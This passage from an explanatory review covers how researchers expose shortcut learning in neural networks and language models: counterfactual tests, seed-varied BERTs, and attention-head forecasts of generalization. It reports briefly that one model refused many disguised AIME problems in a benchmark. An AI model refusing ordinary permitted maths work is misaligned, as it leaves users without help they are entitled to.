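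Including the longer format in training raised this to 44%, but accuracy on real three-digit sums stayed near zero. Shintani found that models at this stage were treating the hundreds digit of the answer as a sign that the tens column had carried. This works in two-digit addition, where the hundreds digit is 1 if the tens column carried and 0 otherwise. A model that does this could correctly answer any number of two-digit sums withheld at random, and its mistake would show only with three-digit numbers.

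## Changing the test to expose shortcuts

Anyone who can use a model can change the questions they ask it, while few people can remove examples from its training data and retrain it. If a shortcut and the intended procedure give different answers to a new question, the model's answer is evidence of which one it used.

Geirhos and colleagues set this out as a research program in 2020, arguing that many seemingly unrelated failures, from misread X-rays to misidentified animals, came from networks learning shortcuts. They sorted decision rules by which data the rules work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new data of the same kind, so an ordinary test catches them. Shortcuts work on both, so exposing them takes a test on a different kind of data.

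### Cows on beaches

If nearly all the cows in a network's training photographs stand on grass, the network could learn to detect either the animal or the grass, and both rules would work well on similar photographs. The two rules give different answers for a photograph of a cow on a beach, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognize the cow there.

That failure alone is fairly weak evidence, since the network might handle any unusual scene badly. Keeping the usual background and removing the animal is a more informative test, because a network that relies on the background should then report animals that aren't there. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that labeled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. An empty hillside is not unusual, so general difficulty with unusual scenes would not explain this error.

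Another design puts the two rules in conflict. Geirhos and colleagues show networks a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. Standard networks classify it as an elephant, which suggests that they rely on texture and largely ignore overall shape. The wrong answer shows which rule the network used, just as answering 84 to 47 + 38 pointed to the nearest-example guesser. The HANS test applies this design to sentence inference.

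### Recombining familiar words

Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". This ability to recombine known parts is called systematic generalization. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN to test it in neural networks. SCAN is a set of 20,910 simple commands, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. A network that had learned how each word affects the action sequence could translate every command, including ones not in its training data.

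Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the standard design for language before transformers, on commands that the networks read one word at a time. They split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

| Commands left out of training | Example of a test command | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | jump opposite right after walk around right thrice | 99.8% |
| Those needing more than 22 actions | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice | 20.8% |
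| Every combination with "turn left" | turn left thrice | 90.3% |
| Every combination with "jump" | jump twice | 1.2% |

In the last case, the training data included "jump" by itself many times. It also included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, which gave plenty of evidence about what "twice" does. The networks still could not translate "jump twice".

According to Lake and Baroni, "turn left" was so much easier because its action, LTURN, also appears in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left". The networks therefore saw LTURN in many contexts but saw JUMP only on its own. If the networks had learned a rule that "twice" repeats whatever comes before it, this difference would not have mattered.

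One objection is that nothing in the training data showed that "jump" combines with other words the way "walk" does. Lake and Baroni therefore added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. With 8 of them, the best network translated 38.3% of the remaining combinations correctly, and with 32 it translated 88.4% correctly. The gradual improvement suggests that the network did not learn a general rule as soon as it had evidence that the rule applied.

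Even networks that did well made odd errors. In a typical run of the "turn left" experiment, one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were conjunctions containing a plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice", a pattern that can't be seen from its high overall accuracy.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) instead introduced a new recurrent design that did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also improved on the recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not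 fully learned any of the rules.

Lake and Baroni had proposed changing the training instead, by exposing a network to many learning environments with similar rules. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, they did this with a standard transformer. They trained it on a long series of small artificial grammars in which word meanings kept changing, so memorizing meanings did not help. Afterwards, given a few examples from a new grammar, it combined the new words about as systematically as people did.

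That transformer had no special component for handling rules, so the right training can be enough to produce systematic behavior. Chan and colleagues similarly found that small transformers became more rule-based when trained on prompts that required a rule. Architecture still matters, since new designs improved performance on SCAN without this kind of training. But knowing only that a network is a transformer isn't enough to predict whether it will respond correctly to "dax twice".

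### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Large language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find a combination of words that is new to them. Researchers can instead keep a familiar task and change one of its rules. For example, they can ask for sums in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 47 and 38 in base 9, we first add 7 and 8 to get fifteen, which is one nine and six left over. We write down the 6 and carry the 1, and the answer is 86. A model that relies on remembered base-10 sums would answer 85.

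In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four language models on 11 tasks with changed rules, which they call counterfactual tasks. The table shows results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program does | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
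| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 could barely do the changed version at all.

A model could fail these tasks by ignoring the new rule. Wu and colleagues checked for this with easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 answered 90% of those correctly, and it always gave the correct starting positions for the knights and bishops. They conclude that the models often relied on procedures specific to the usual version of a task. They also say that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, since most scores on the changed tasks were above chance.

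The changed tasks might also be inherently harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10. But GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60.2%) than in base 9, even though sums in base 8 are longer still. It also did better in base 16 (74.0%) than in base 11 (56.5%). Bases 8 and 16 are more common than bases 9 and 11, so familiarity seems to matter as well as difficulty. GPT-4 could have remembered more sums in the common bases or learned to carry more reliably in them, but we can't tell which from these scores.

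With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. In base 8, a single example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%. The examples did not change the model's weights, so the original scores understated what it could do. Those scores reflected the procedure GPT-4 used in response to one prompt. Someone who assumed it was the model's only procedure would have predicted far too many errors on the prompts with examples.

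More recent models still do poorly at arithmetic in unusual bases. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available reasoning models arithmetic problems with numbers of up to ten digits, and 32 attempts at each. The models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems. One model with 7 billion parameters failed on 6% of the three-digit problems and 74% of the four-digit ones.

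The repeated attempts also show that a single score can be misleading. The smallest model solved only 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt, but 98% within 32 attempts. Guessing would rarely produce the right answer from hundreds of possibilities, so the model probably had a workable procedure that it carried out unreliably. The same model never solved long multiplications in base 7 within 32 attempts, yet a test with one attempt per problem would have given it a low score on both tasks.

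### Altered alphabets

Letter-string analogies test analogical reasoning. If "abcd" becomes "abce", then "ijkl" should become "ijkm", because the last letter moves forward by one. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) traces a dispute about these puzzles to a 2023 study by Webb, Holyoak and Lu. They reported that GPT-3, without any worked examples, matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including this one, and took this as evidence that it could reason by analogy.

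The puzzles use the alphabet, which is so familiar that GPT-3 might have been reproducing parts of its training data. *Response* (2023), a reply to Webb, Holyoak and Lu, tested this with variants less likely to appear in training data, such as puzzles with larger steps between letters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) used shuffled alphabets and alphabets of symbols. If a made-up alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z, then replacing the last letter of "mqa" with the next one gives "mqt". A model that used the ordinary alphabet instead would answer "mqb".

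According to Long and colleagues, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with the altered alphabets, while people did about as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less general than people's.

Webb and colleagues offered another explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). With a shuffled alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position, which requires counting. GPT-4 solved the puzzles at a roughly human level when it could run code to do the counting, but did significantly worse when it couldn't.

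This is good evidence that GPT-4 could often find the relation between the strings. But Lewis and Mitchell were also right that its success depended on familiar material, because with the ordinary alphabet it could use a memorized order instead of counting. GPT-4 seems to have memorized the order of the letters rather than the analogy, which the drop in accuracy alone could not have shown.

In 2026, Long and colleagues gave five models shuffled-alphabet puzzles. The tasks included extending a sequence, sorting one, and correcting a wrong letter. Some puzzles used neighboring letters of the shuffled alphabet, and others used every second letter.

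| Model | Neighboring letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in an earlier study scored 51.5% on the version with every second letter. The failure that Lewis and Mitchell found has almost disappeared in the best of these models but persists in others. When asked to correct a wrong letter in a sequence of every second letter, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded only 3% of the time and GLM-5.3 only 7%.

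Long and colleagues did not test the weaker models on ordinary alphabets, so we can't conclude that these models are reciting the ordinary alphabet or tell how much of their difficulty comes from the shuffling. GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when only the spacing changed. The amount of reasoning also mattered, since GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on neighboring letters at its lowest reasoning setting.

Language models are still weak at counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a list. The median model gave exact answers up to about 50 items and then failed abruptly. Letting models reason before answering did not raise the median. The limit also depended on what the list looked like. One leading model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs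 (§) did. A procedure that added one for each item would not depend on the punctuation.

A shuffled alphabet has only 26 letters, all different, so this limit doesn't directly explain failures on the analogies. But it does show that a model can have trouble with a supporting step that people barely notice.

### Reworded school mathematics

GSM8K is a widely used collection of school mathematics problems. Because it is public, models may have seen its questions in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and then tested 25 models. The steps needed to solve a question stayed the same across versions.

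They also added statements that seem relevant but do not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
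|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were trying to reproduce the steps of solutions in their training data rather than reasoning logically. The irrelevant statements provide much stronger evidence for this than the new names and numbers, because they caused far larger drops in accuracy. In the kiwi question, the models subtracted the number in the irrelevant statement without checking whether the question called for it. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant statement, generally did not fix the problem.

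The smaller drops have not held up as well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change in accuracy with new names and numbers. The new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer statistically significant in 4 of the 8.

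Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic was an unlikely explanation for the drop because models such as Gemma-2-9b were almost perfect at adding numbers of up to four digits. That may well be true of Gemma-2-9b, but Długosz and colleagues found that the reason for the drop varied from model to model. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the calculation, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the prompt had the model list the known quantities first, so the model may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

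In their reply to statistical criticism, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that an ideal reasoner who understood a question would answer every version of it correctly, so any variation in accuracy is a sign of imperfect reasoning. This is a reasonable definition of ideal reasoning, but an imperfect reasoner might be using a shortcut or following the right procedure with occasional slips. We need to know which to predict how its behavior will generalize.

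Later models cope better with reworded problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the same 100 questions in several ways. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the researchers added distracting material, and the stronger models mostly coped with paraphrases and changes of format. Arithmetic is no longer much of an obstacle at this level either. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a model calculated reliably in its written reasoning, and having it write code instead made it less robust to changes in the problems.

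### Other reasons for a drop

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) shows that a drop in accuracy can have many causes. It makes problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, harder by disguising their text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, it reverses the order of the words, writes the text back and forth across a grid, or alternates the words with those of another problem. The prompt always explains how to recover the original.

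GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy. The openly available models had average accuracy drops of up to 54%, and some disguises reduced a model's accuracy by as much as 100%. Claude 4.6 Opus also lost accuracy, but because it refused to answer many of the disguised problems. Refusals were scored as wrong, though they provide no evidence about how the model does mathematics. Answers were also scored as wrong if the model reached its length limit before finishing, which is more likely when it has to decode the problem first.

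Longer tasks can lower accuracy even when the problems are not disguised. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last one. The openly available models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem when they had already worked through others. Any change that makes a model read or write more could therefore reduce its accuracy, whether or not the model was using a shortcut.

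To argue that a model used a shortcut, a researcher needs a comparison test that is as hard as the changed test but still lets the shortcut work. In the kiwi problem, for example, the irrelevant statement could be just as long but contain no number. If the model then answered 190, length would not explain its earlier mistake. The base 8 results provided a similar comparison for base 9, because the arithmetic was at least as awkward but the base was more familiar.

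Even a well-controlled test reveals little about where in the model the failure occurs. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) makes this point about the research on irrelevant statements and examines which internal parts of a model are responsible.

### From one failure to the next

A drop in accuracy helps us forecast further failures only if it leads to a claim about the model's procedure that also applies to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal marker in the image, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Anyone who knew this could have forecast poor results at the next new hospital.

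One could also forecast from the kiwi mistake that models will use other irrelevant numbers in their calculations. Mirzadeh and colleagues give an example from o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 in total at today's prices, and the question includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The model subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. This mistake fits the forecast, but o1-preview still answered 77.4% of such questions correctly. A more useful forecast would have to specify which irrelevant statements mislead the model.

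Dai and Fan also used the pattern of errors in their counting test to test an explanation. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 short. If the model was counting correctly but dropping the hundred when it wrote the digits, the error should disappear when it wrote the number in words. The error persisted, accounting for 32 of 47 wrong answers with digits and 31 of 62 with words. Dai and Fan concluded that the model lost the hundred before it wrote its final answer, though possibly while writing out its reasoning.

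Forecasts from altered tests also have to be more accurate than forecasts from ordinary test scores. Wu and colleagues found that, on most tasks, models that did better on the usual version also did better on the changed one. An ordinary score therefore gives some idea of how a model will perform under a changed rule, even if we know nothing about the procedure it uses.

Dai and Fan's results pass a version of this test. Models that could count further also tended to complete longer tasks, as measured by the research organization METR, even after Dai and Fan controlled for general ability. They had reason to expect this, because they had proposed counting as a simple case of work in which every step depends on everything before it. They describe this explanation as a hypothesis, since they have not shown that a model needs to count well to do long tasks.

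## Models trained alike that generalize differently

The models in Dai and Fan's counting test differed in size, training data and much else, so many things could explain why some counted further than others. Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by training many models themselves on the same data, changing only the random seed or a few settings. They choose training data that fit at least two rules, check that every model does well on new ID inputs, then compare the models on OOD inputs where the rules disagree.

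The networks were all trained on the same examples, so the choice of examples can't explain why they behave differently. Having many networks also lets researchers test forecasts. If networks with a certain internal feature tend to follow a different rule from networks without it, that feature may help predict what another network will do.

### One hundred fine-tuned BERTs

Models trained alike can also generalize differently when their training data is not artificial. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The 100 runs differed only in the order of the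 training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

McCoy and colleagues then ran the models on HANS, a test from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). HANS targets three heuristics that a model could easily learn from MNLI.

| Heuristic | What it assumes a sentence implies | Example of a wrong inference |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
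| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

HANS includes pairs where each heuristic gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. A model that follows a heuristic will do very well on the first kind and very badly on the second.

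On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%. The range was even wider, from 0% to 66%, on one of the simplest types, where subject and object swap places and the model has to recognize, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

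The BERTs differed in how strongly they relied on word overlap, but none of them had learned the intended procedure. Guessing would score 50%, and even the best models scored only modestly above that on swapped sentences. None scored above 4% on passive sentences, such as the doctor and actor example in the table.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that the cause is underspecification, described in the first section, and that the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which solution a network reaches. They suggest using networks with stronger built-in biases, or training data that cover more kinds of sentences.

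The choice of pretrained model also matters. In *Generalization in NLI* (2021), a larger version of BERT scored 72% overall on HANS with one training program and 78% with another. RoBERTa-large, a related model, scored 80% and 82%. The average for McCoy and colleagues' 100 models works out to about 57%. The larger models' scores varied by only a few points between runs, but each set had only three runs and could easily have missed an unusual one. Overall scores can also hide wide variation between runs on one type of sentence.

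McCoy and colleagues measured how differently the models behaved, without looking inside them for a feature that could have forecast the differences.

### Three rules for parentheses

Li and colleagues looked for such a feature in their 270 parenthesis classifiers. Let d(j) be the number of opening parentheses minus the number of closing ones in the first j symbols of a string. For a string of n symbols, the three rules are:

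- **Equal-count:** answer "true" if d(n) = 0.
- **Nested:** answer "true" if d(n) = 0 and d(j) is never negative.
- **First-symbol:** answer "true" if the string begins with an opening parenthesis.

| String | d after each symbol | Equal-count | Nested | First-symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | true |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | false | false | true |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | true |
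| )( | −1, 0 | true | false | false |

The first two strings are like the training data, where equal-count and nested always agree. The last two are out-of-distribution, and both are needed to tell the three rules apart. A model that answers "true" to "())(" could be following equal-count or first-symbol, and one that answers "false" to ")(" could be following nested or first-symbol.

The out-of-distribution test had 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting. Li and colleagues scored each model by the share it labeled "false", so the nested rule scores 100% and the equal-count rule scores 0%. The first-symbol rule scores about 55%, because it labels "false" the roughly 55% of strings that begin with a closing parenthesis. A model that guessed at random would score about the same, so the researchers also compared the models' answers string by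 string. The 18 first-symbol models gave almost identical answers and formed a cluster separate from the equal-count and nested clusters.

Models in the nested cluster follow the nested rule only approximately. Just three models followed it perfectly and 28 scored at least 90%, whereas 66 followed the equal-count rule perfectly. Many of the deeper models fell in between. A forecast that a model will be "nested" therefore means it will be closer to that rule than to the alternatives.

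The second population was 79 small language models trained to turn statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first helping verb or the main clause's helping verb to the front. In the training sentences, these were always the same word.

Moving the main clause's verb and moving the first verb produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and the second gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The 79 models had the same design and settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All of them were perfect on new sentences of the kind they had seen in training, but they varied in which verb they moved in sentences of an unfamiliar kind.

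### Depth, weight decay and chance

Each parenthesis model had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, and was trained with one of three levels of weight decay. Li and colleagues trained 15 models for each of the 18 combinations, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data.

| Layers | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
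| 1 | 18 of 30 followed first-symbol, the rest equal-count | All followed equal-count |
| 2 | Tended toward nested | More reliably nested |
| 3 | Varied widely | Shifted toward equal-count |

Developers often think of weight decay as favoring simpler solutions. If it does, which of these rules is simpler depends on the network's depth, since the same weight decay setting favored the nested rule in two-layer models and the equal-count rule in the others. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference.

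Even with the settings fixed, changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could shift a model's OOD score by more than 90 percentage points. Someone who knew a model's depth and weight decay could sometimes be certain of its rule, as with one-layer models trained with weight decay, but otherwise would need to examine the individual model.

### Forecasting the rule from attention

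Each attention head in a transformer draws information from earlier symbols in different proportions. The parenthesis models give their answer at a marker after the last symbol, so Li and colleagues examined how each head distributed its attention over the string at that marker.

Li and colleagues looked for heads that separate the positions where d is negative from the rest. In "())(", only the third symbol has a negative d, so a head separates the two kinds of position if it gives that symbol either more attention than any other symbol or less. They call a head hierarchical if it separates them in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds. Unlike the equal-count rule, the nested rule depends on whether d ever goes below zero, so they expected models with hierarchical heads to follow the nested rule.

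One-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nested rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings scored above 50% on the OOD test. However, only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had a head that met the definition.

The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most two-layer models leaned toward the nested rule anyway. The tests on held-out models described in the first section are more informative. Forecasts based on the heads were more accurate than forecasts based on depth and weight decay only when the held-out models had an unfamiliar combination of settings. There is also some evidence from models with identical settings. Wherever a combination of settings produced a mix of OOD behavior, models with hierarchical heads generally scored higher than those without.

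The other forecast from attention used general statistics, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string and how large the largest weight is. None of these is specific to nesting, yet a standard statistical model using them predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. The attention patterns clearly contain information about which rule a model will follow, but the researchers' idea of what nesting requires may not have been needed to extract it.

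The question models provide a cleaner test because they all have the same settings, so the settings can't help predict how they generalize. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three layers that focused on the main clause's helping verb just before the model produced the question. On familiar sentences, 59 of the 79 models had such a head. Using this head alone to predict which held-out models would move the right verb in unfamiliar sentences gave a ranking score of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the general attention statistics and 0.5 for guessing.

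In this population, 76% of the models with the head favored the main clause's verb out of distribution, and 85% of the models that favored it had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models favored the main clause's verb. Predicting that every model would favor it would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, while predicting from the presence of the head would have been right about 72% of the time. The head is informative about the rule, but predictions based on it would still have been wrong for about 28% of the models.

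### Heads that work against the rule they forecast

An attention head could predict which rule a model follows because the model uses the head to follow that rule, or because the head and the rule tend to come from the same kind of training. To find out which, Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns in the parenthesis models by making every head spread its attention evenly over the earlier symbols. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with evenly spread attention, so a model could in principle still follow the nested rule.

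Nearly all the hierarchical heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head always favors positions where d is negative. A sign-matching head favors those positions only if d is also negative at the end of the string, and otherwise favors the rest. Both types favor the last two symbols of "()))", where d ends at −2. In "())(", d is negative only at the third symbol and ends at 0, so a violation-detecting head favors the third symbol and a sign-matching head favors the other three. Every string in the OOD test ends at 0, so the two types are easy to tell apart there.

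After the ablation, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nested rule less closely, as one would expect if those heads help carry out the rule. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more closely, so those heads were suppressing the rule. Yet the presence of either type of head predicted about equally well that a model would follow the rule. Li and colleagues found the same results when they ablated one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

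This result depends on sorting the heads by their behavior on the OOD strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings became violation-detecting on the OOD ones. When Li and colleagues instead sorted the heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nested rule. Anyone forecasting how a model will generalize would have only the familiar strings, so the heads they relied on might well include many that help with the rule.

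The question models offer a clearer example of a feature that indicates how a model generalizes without causing it. Ablating the heads that focused on the main clause's verb changed the models' OOD scores by less than one percentage point on average, and every model remained perfect on familiar sentences. Li and colleagues therefore treat the suppression in the parenthesis models as proof that such suppression can occur, rather than as a general result.

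The ablations also showed that testing a component only on familiar inputs can hide its importance. Ablating all the attention patterns lowered the parenthesis models' accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6% on average, but it often had a large effect on the OOD strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup components that make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on OOD strings.

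### Whether a useful sign has to be a cause

Li and colleagues argue that interpretability research can be useful without identifying causes. If a model has several backup components, ablating one of them may reveal little about the model's procedure, but that procedure may still leave visible traces in the model's attention. Predicting how the model will treat new inputs requires working out which rule it follows, and a reliable trace is enough for that, even if the trace doesn't cause the model's behavior.

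They call this position instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that a theory can be worth using because it predicts well, whether or not it describes reality. They add that causal findings don't necessarily carry over to new data either. Other researchers have found features that control a model's behavior on one set of inputs but not on another.

The main argument against relying on such signs is that their link to the rule may break. Sign-matching heads, for example, might be connected to the nested rule only in small transformers trained in a certain way. Li and colleagues conjecture that these heads are either a side effect of learning the rule or components that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. If they are a side effect, a change in training could remove them and leave the rule in place. The heads were already a less accurate guide in unfamiliar settings, although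 the link didn't disappear.

A feature that predicts a model's behavior without causing it is also a poor guide to fixing the model. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) list three uses for interpretability: finding the root causes of unwanted behavior, detecting faulty mechanisms, and predicting problems before they arise. Sign-matching heads could help predict problems. But a developer who tried to strengthen these heads to make a model follow the nested rule might make the model less likely to follow it.

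There is evidence that, at least in some settings, signs that help cause a model's behavior predict it better than signs that only correlate with it. Huang and colleagues found that the features that most robustly predicted whether a language model would answer correctly were those with a distinctive causal role. This doesn't directly conflict with Li and colleagues' result, because Huang and colleagues were predicting whether a model would answer particular inputs correctly, while Li and colleagues were predicting which rule a whole model would follow. It seems reasonable to use a non-causal sign for models very similar to those in which researchers found it, and to want causal evidence before relying on it for other models.

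### What pretraining leaves for fine-tuning

McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained BERT and conjectured that the models would vary even more if each were pretrained separately. Yang and Park (2026) studied this kind of variation in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* by pretraining 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds.

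Yang and Park trained the models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, without its coordinates, so a model had to infer any map of the world from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on the new task of giving the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were outside them. The out-of-distribution test mixed cities from the two groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

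All the models ended pretraining with similar error, within a band of 5%. After fine-tuning, the median model answered 89% of familiar questions correctly. On the mixed questions, the models' best scores ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 models, 216 never exceeded 20.5%, the threshold Yang and Park set for real generalization. Always giving the most common angle would score 10%.

The pretraining seed affected the results much more than the fine-tuning seed. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, differences between the pretrained models explained about 74% of the variation in the results. They also combined the starting weights of some models with the data orders of others. Neither the starting weights nor the data order reliably produced a good model alone, so a developer could not count on getting another good model by reusing the starting weights of an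 earlier one.

Yang and Park attribute the differences to the models' representations, the activation patterns that encode each city. A representation affects which reasoning procedures a model can easily learn, though it is not itself a procedure. For example, if a model had an accurate map of the world, a single method for finding angles would work for any four cities. A model with two separate maps could learn to find angles within each but still have no way to relate the maps to each other.

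To test this, Yang and Park gave some models the true coordinates of every city throughout training. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Giving each city another city's coordinates had no such effect, so the improvement came from the correct map and not just from extra information attached to each city.

They also copied representations from one model to another. During a period of further pretraining, and then during fine-tuning, they penalized the receiving model by

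‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the model's activations after the fifth of its six layers, x is the text, and θ and θ_teacher are the weights of the receiving model and of the model it copies. The penalty shrinks as the two sets of activations become more alike. With one of the three best models as the teacher, two poor models that had scored below 10% on mixed questions reached 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the teacher's outputs during pretraining left them at about 7%, even though they then agreed with the teacher on 83% to 84% of next characters.

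Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of language models with ten public pretraining runs at each size used in the experiment. The models learned which city each of 400 invented people lived in, and which country each city was in. They were tested on which country a person lived in, using people they had never been asked this about. At the smaller size, copying from a strong run raised the weakest run's accuracy from 22% to 40%. In a control that instead kept the weak run close to its own original representation, its accuracy reached 26%. Copying worked only from the deeper layers.

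These experiments are strong evidence that changing a model's representation can change how it generalizes. Predicting generalization from the representation was much harder. Summary measures of the maps' geometry had almost no correlation with the models' scores on mixed questions (at most 0.16 in absolute value). The best predictor was a probe for the new task's answer, applied to the model before any fine-tuning, which had a correlation of 0.32 with the final scores. The 10% of models that the probe ranked highest included 7 of the 15 best, while the 10% with the lowest pretraining error included 2.

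Yang and Park predicted generalization more successfully by fine-tuning the models again while penalizing changes to their representations. Models with poor representations could no longer fit even the familiar questions well, and accuracy on those questions separated the models that generalized from the rest with a ranking score of 0.95. This method needs no out-of-distribution data, but it requires fine-tuning the model, so it is closer to a behavioral test than to inspecting a finished network.

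### Forecasting which knowledge will generalize

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) had much more success with a probe. They compared different kinds of knowledge within each model, rather than comparing models that differed only in their random seeds.

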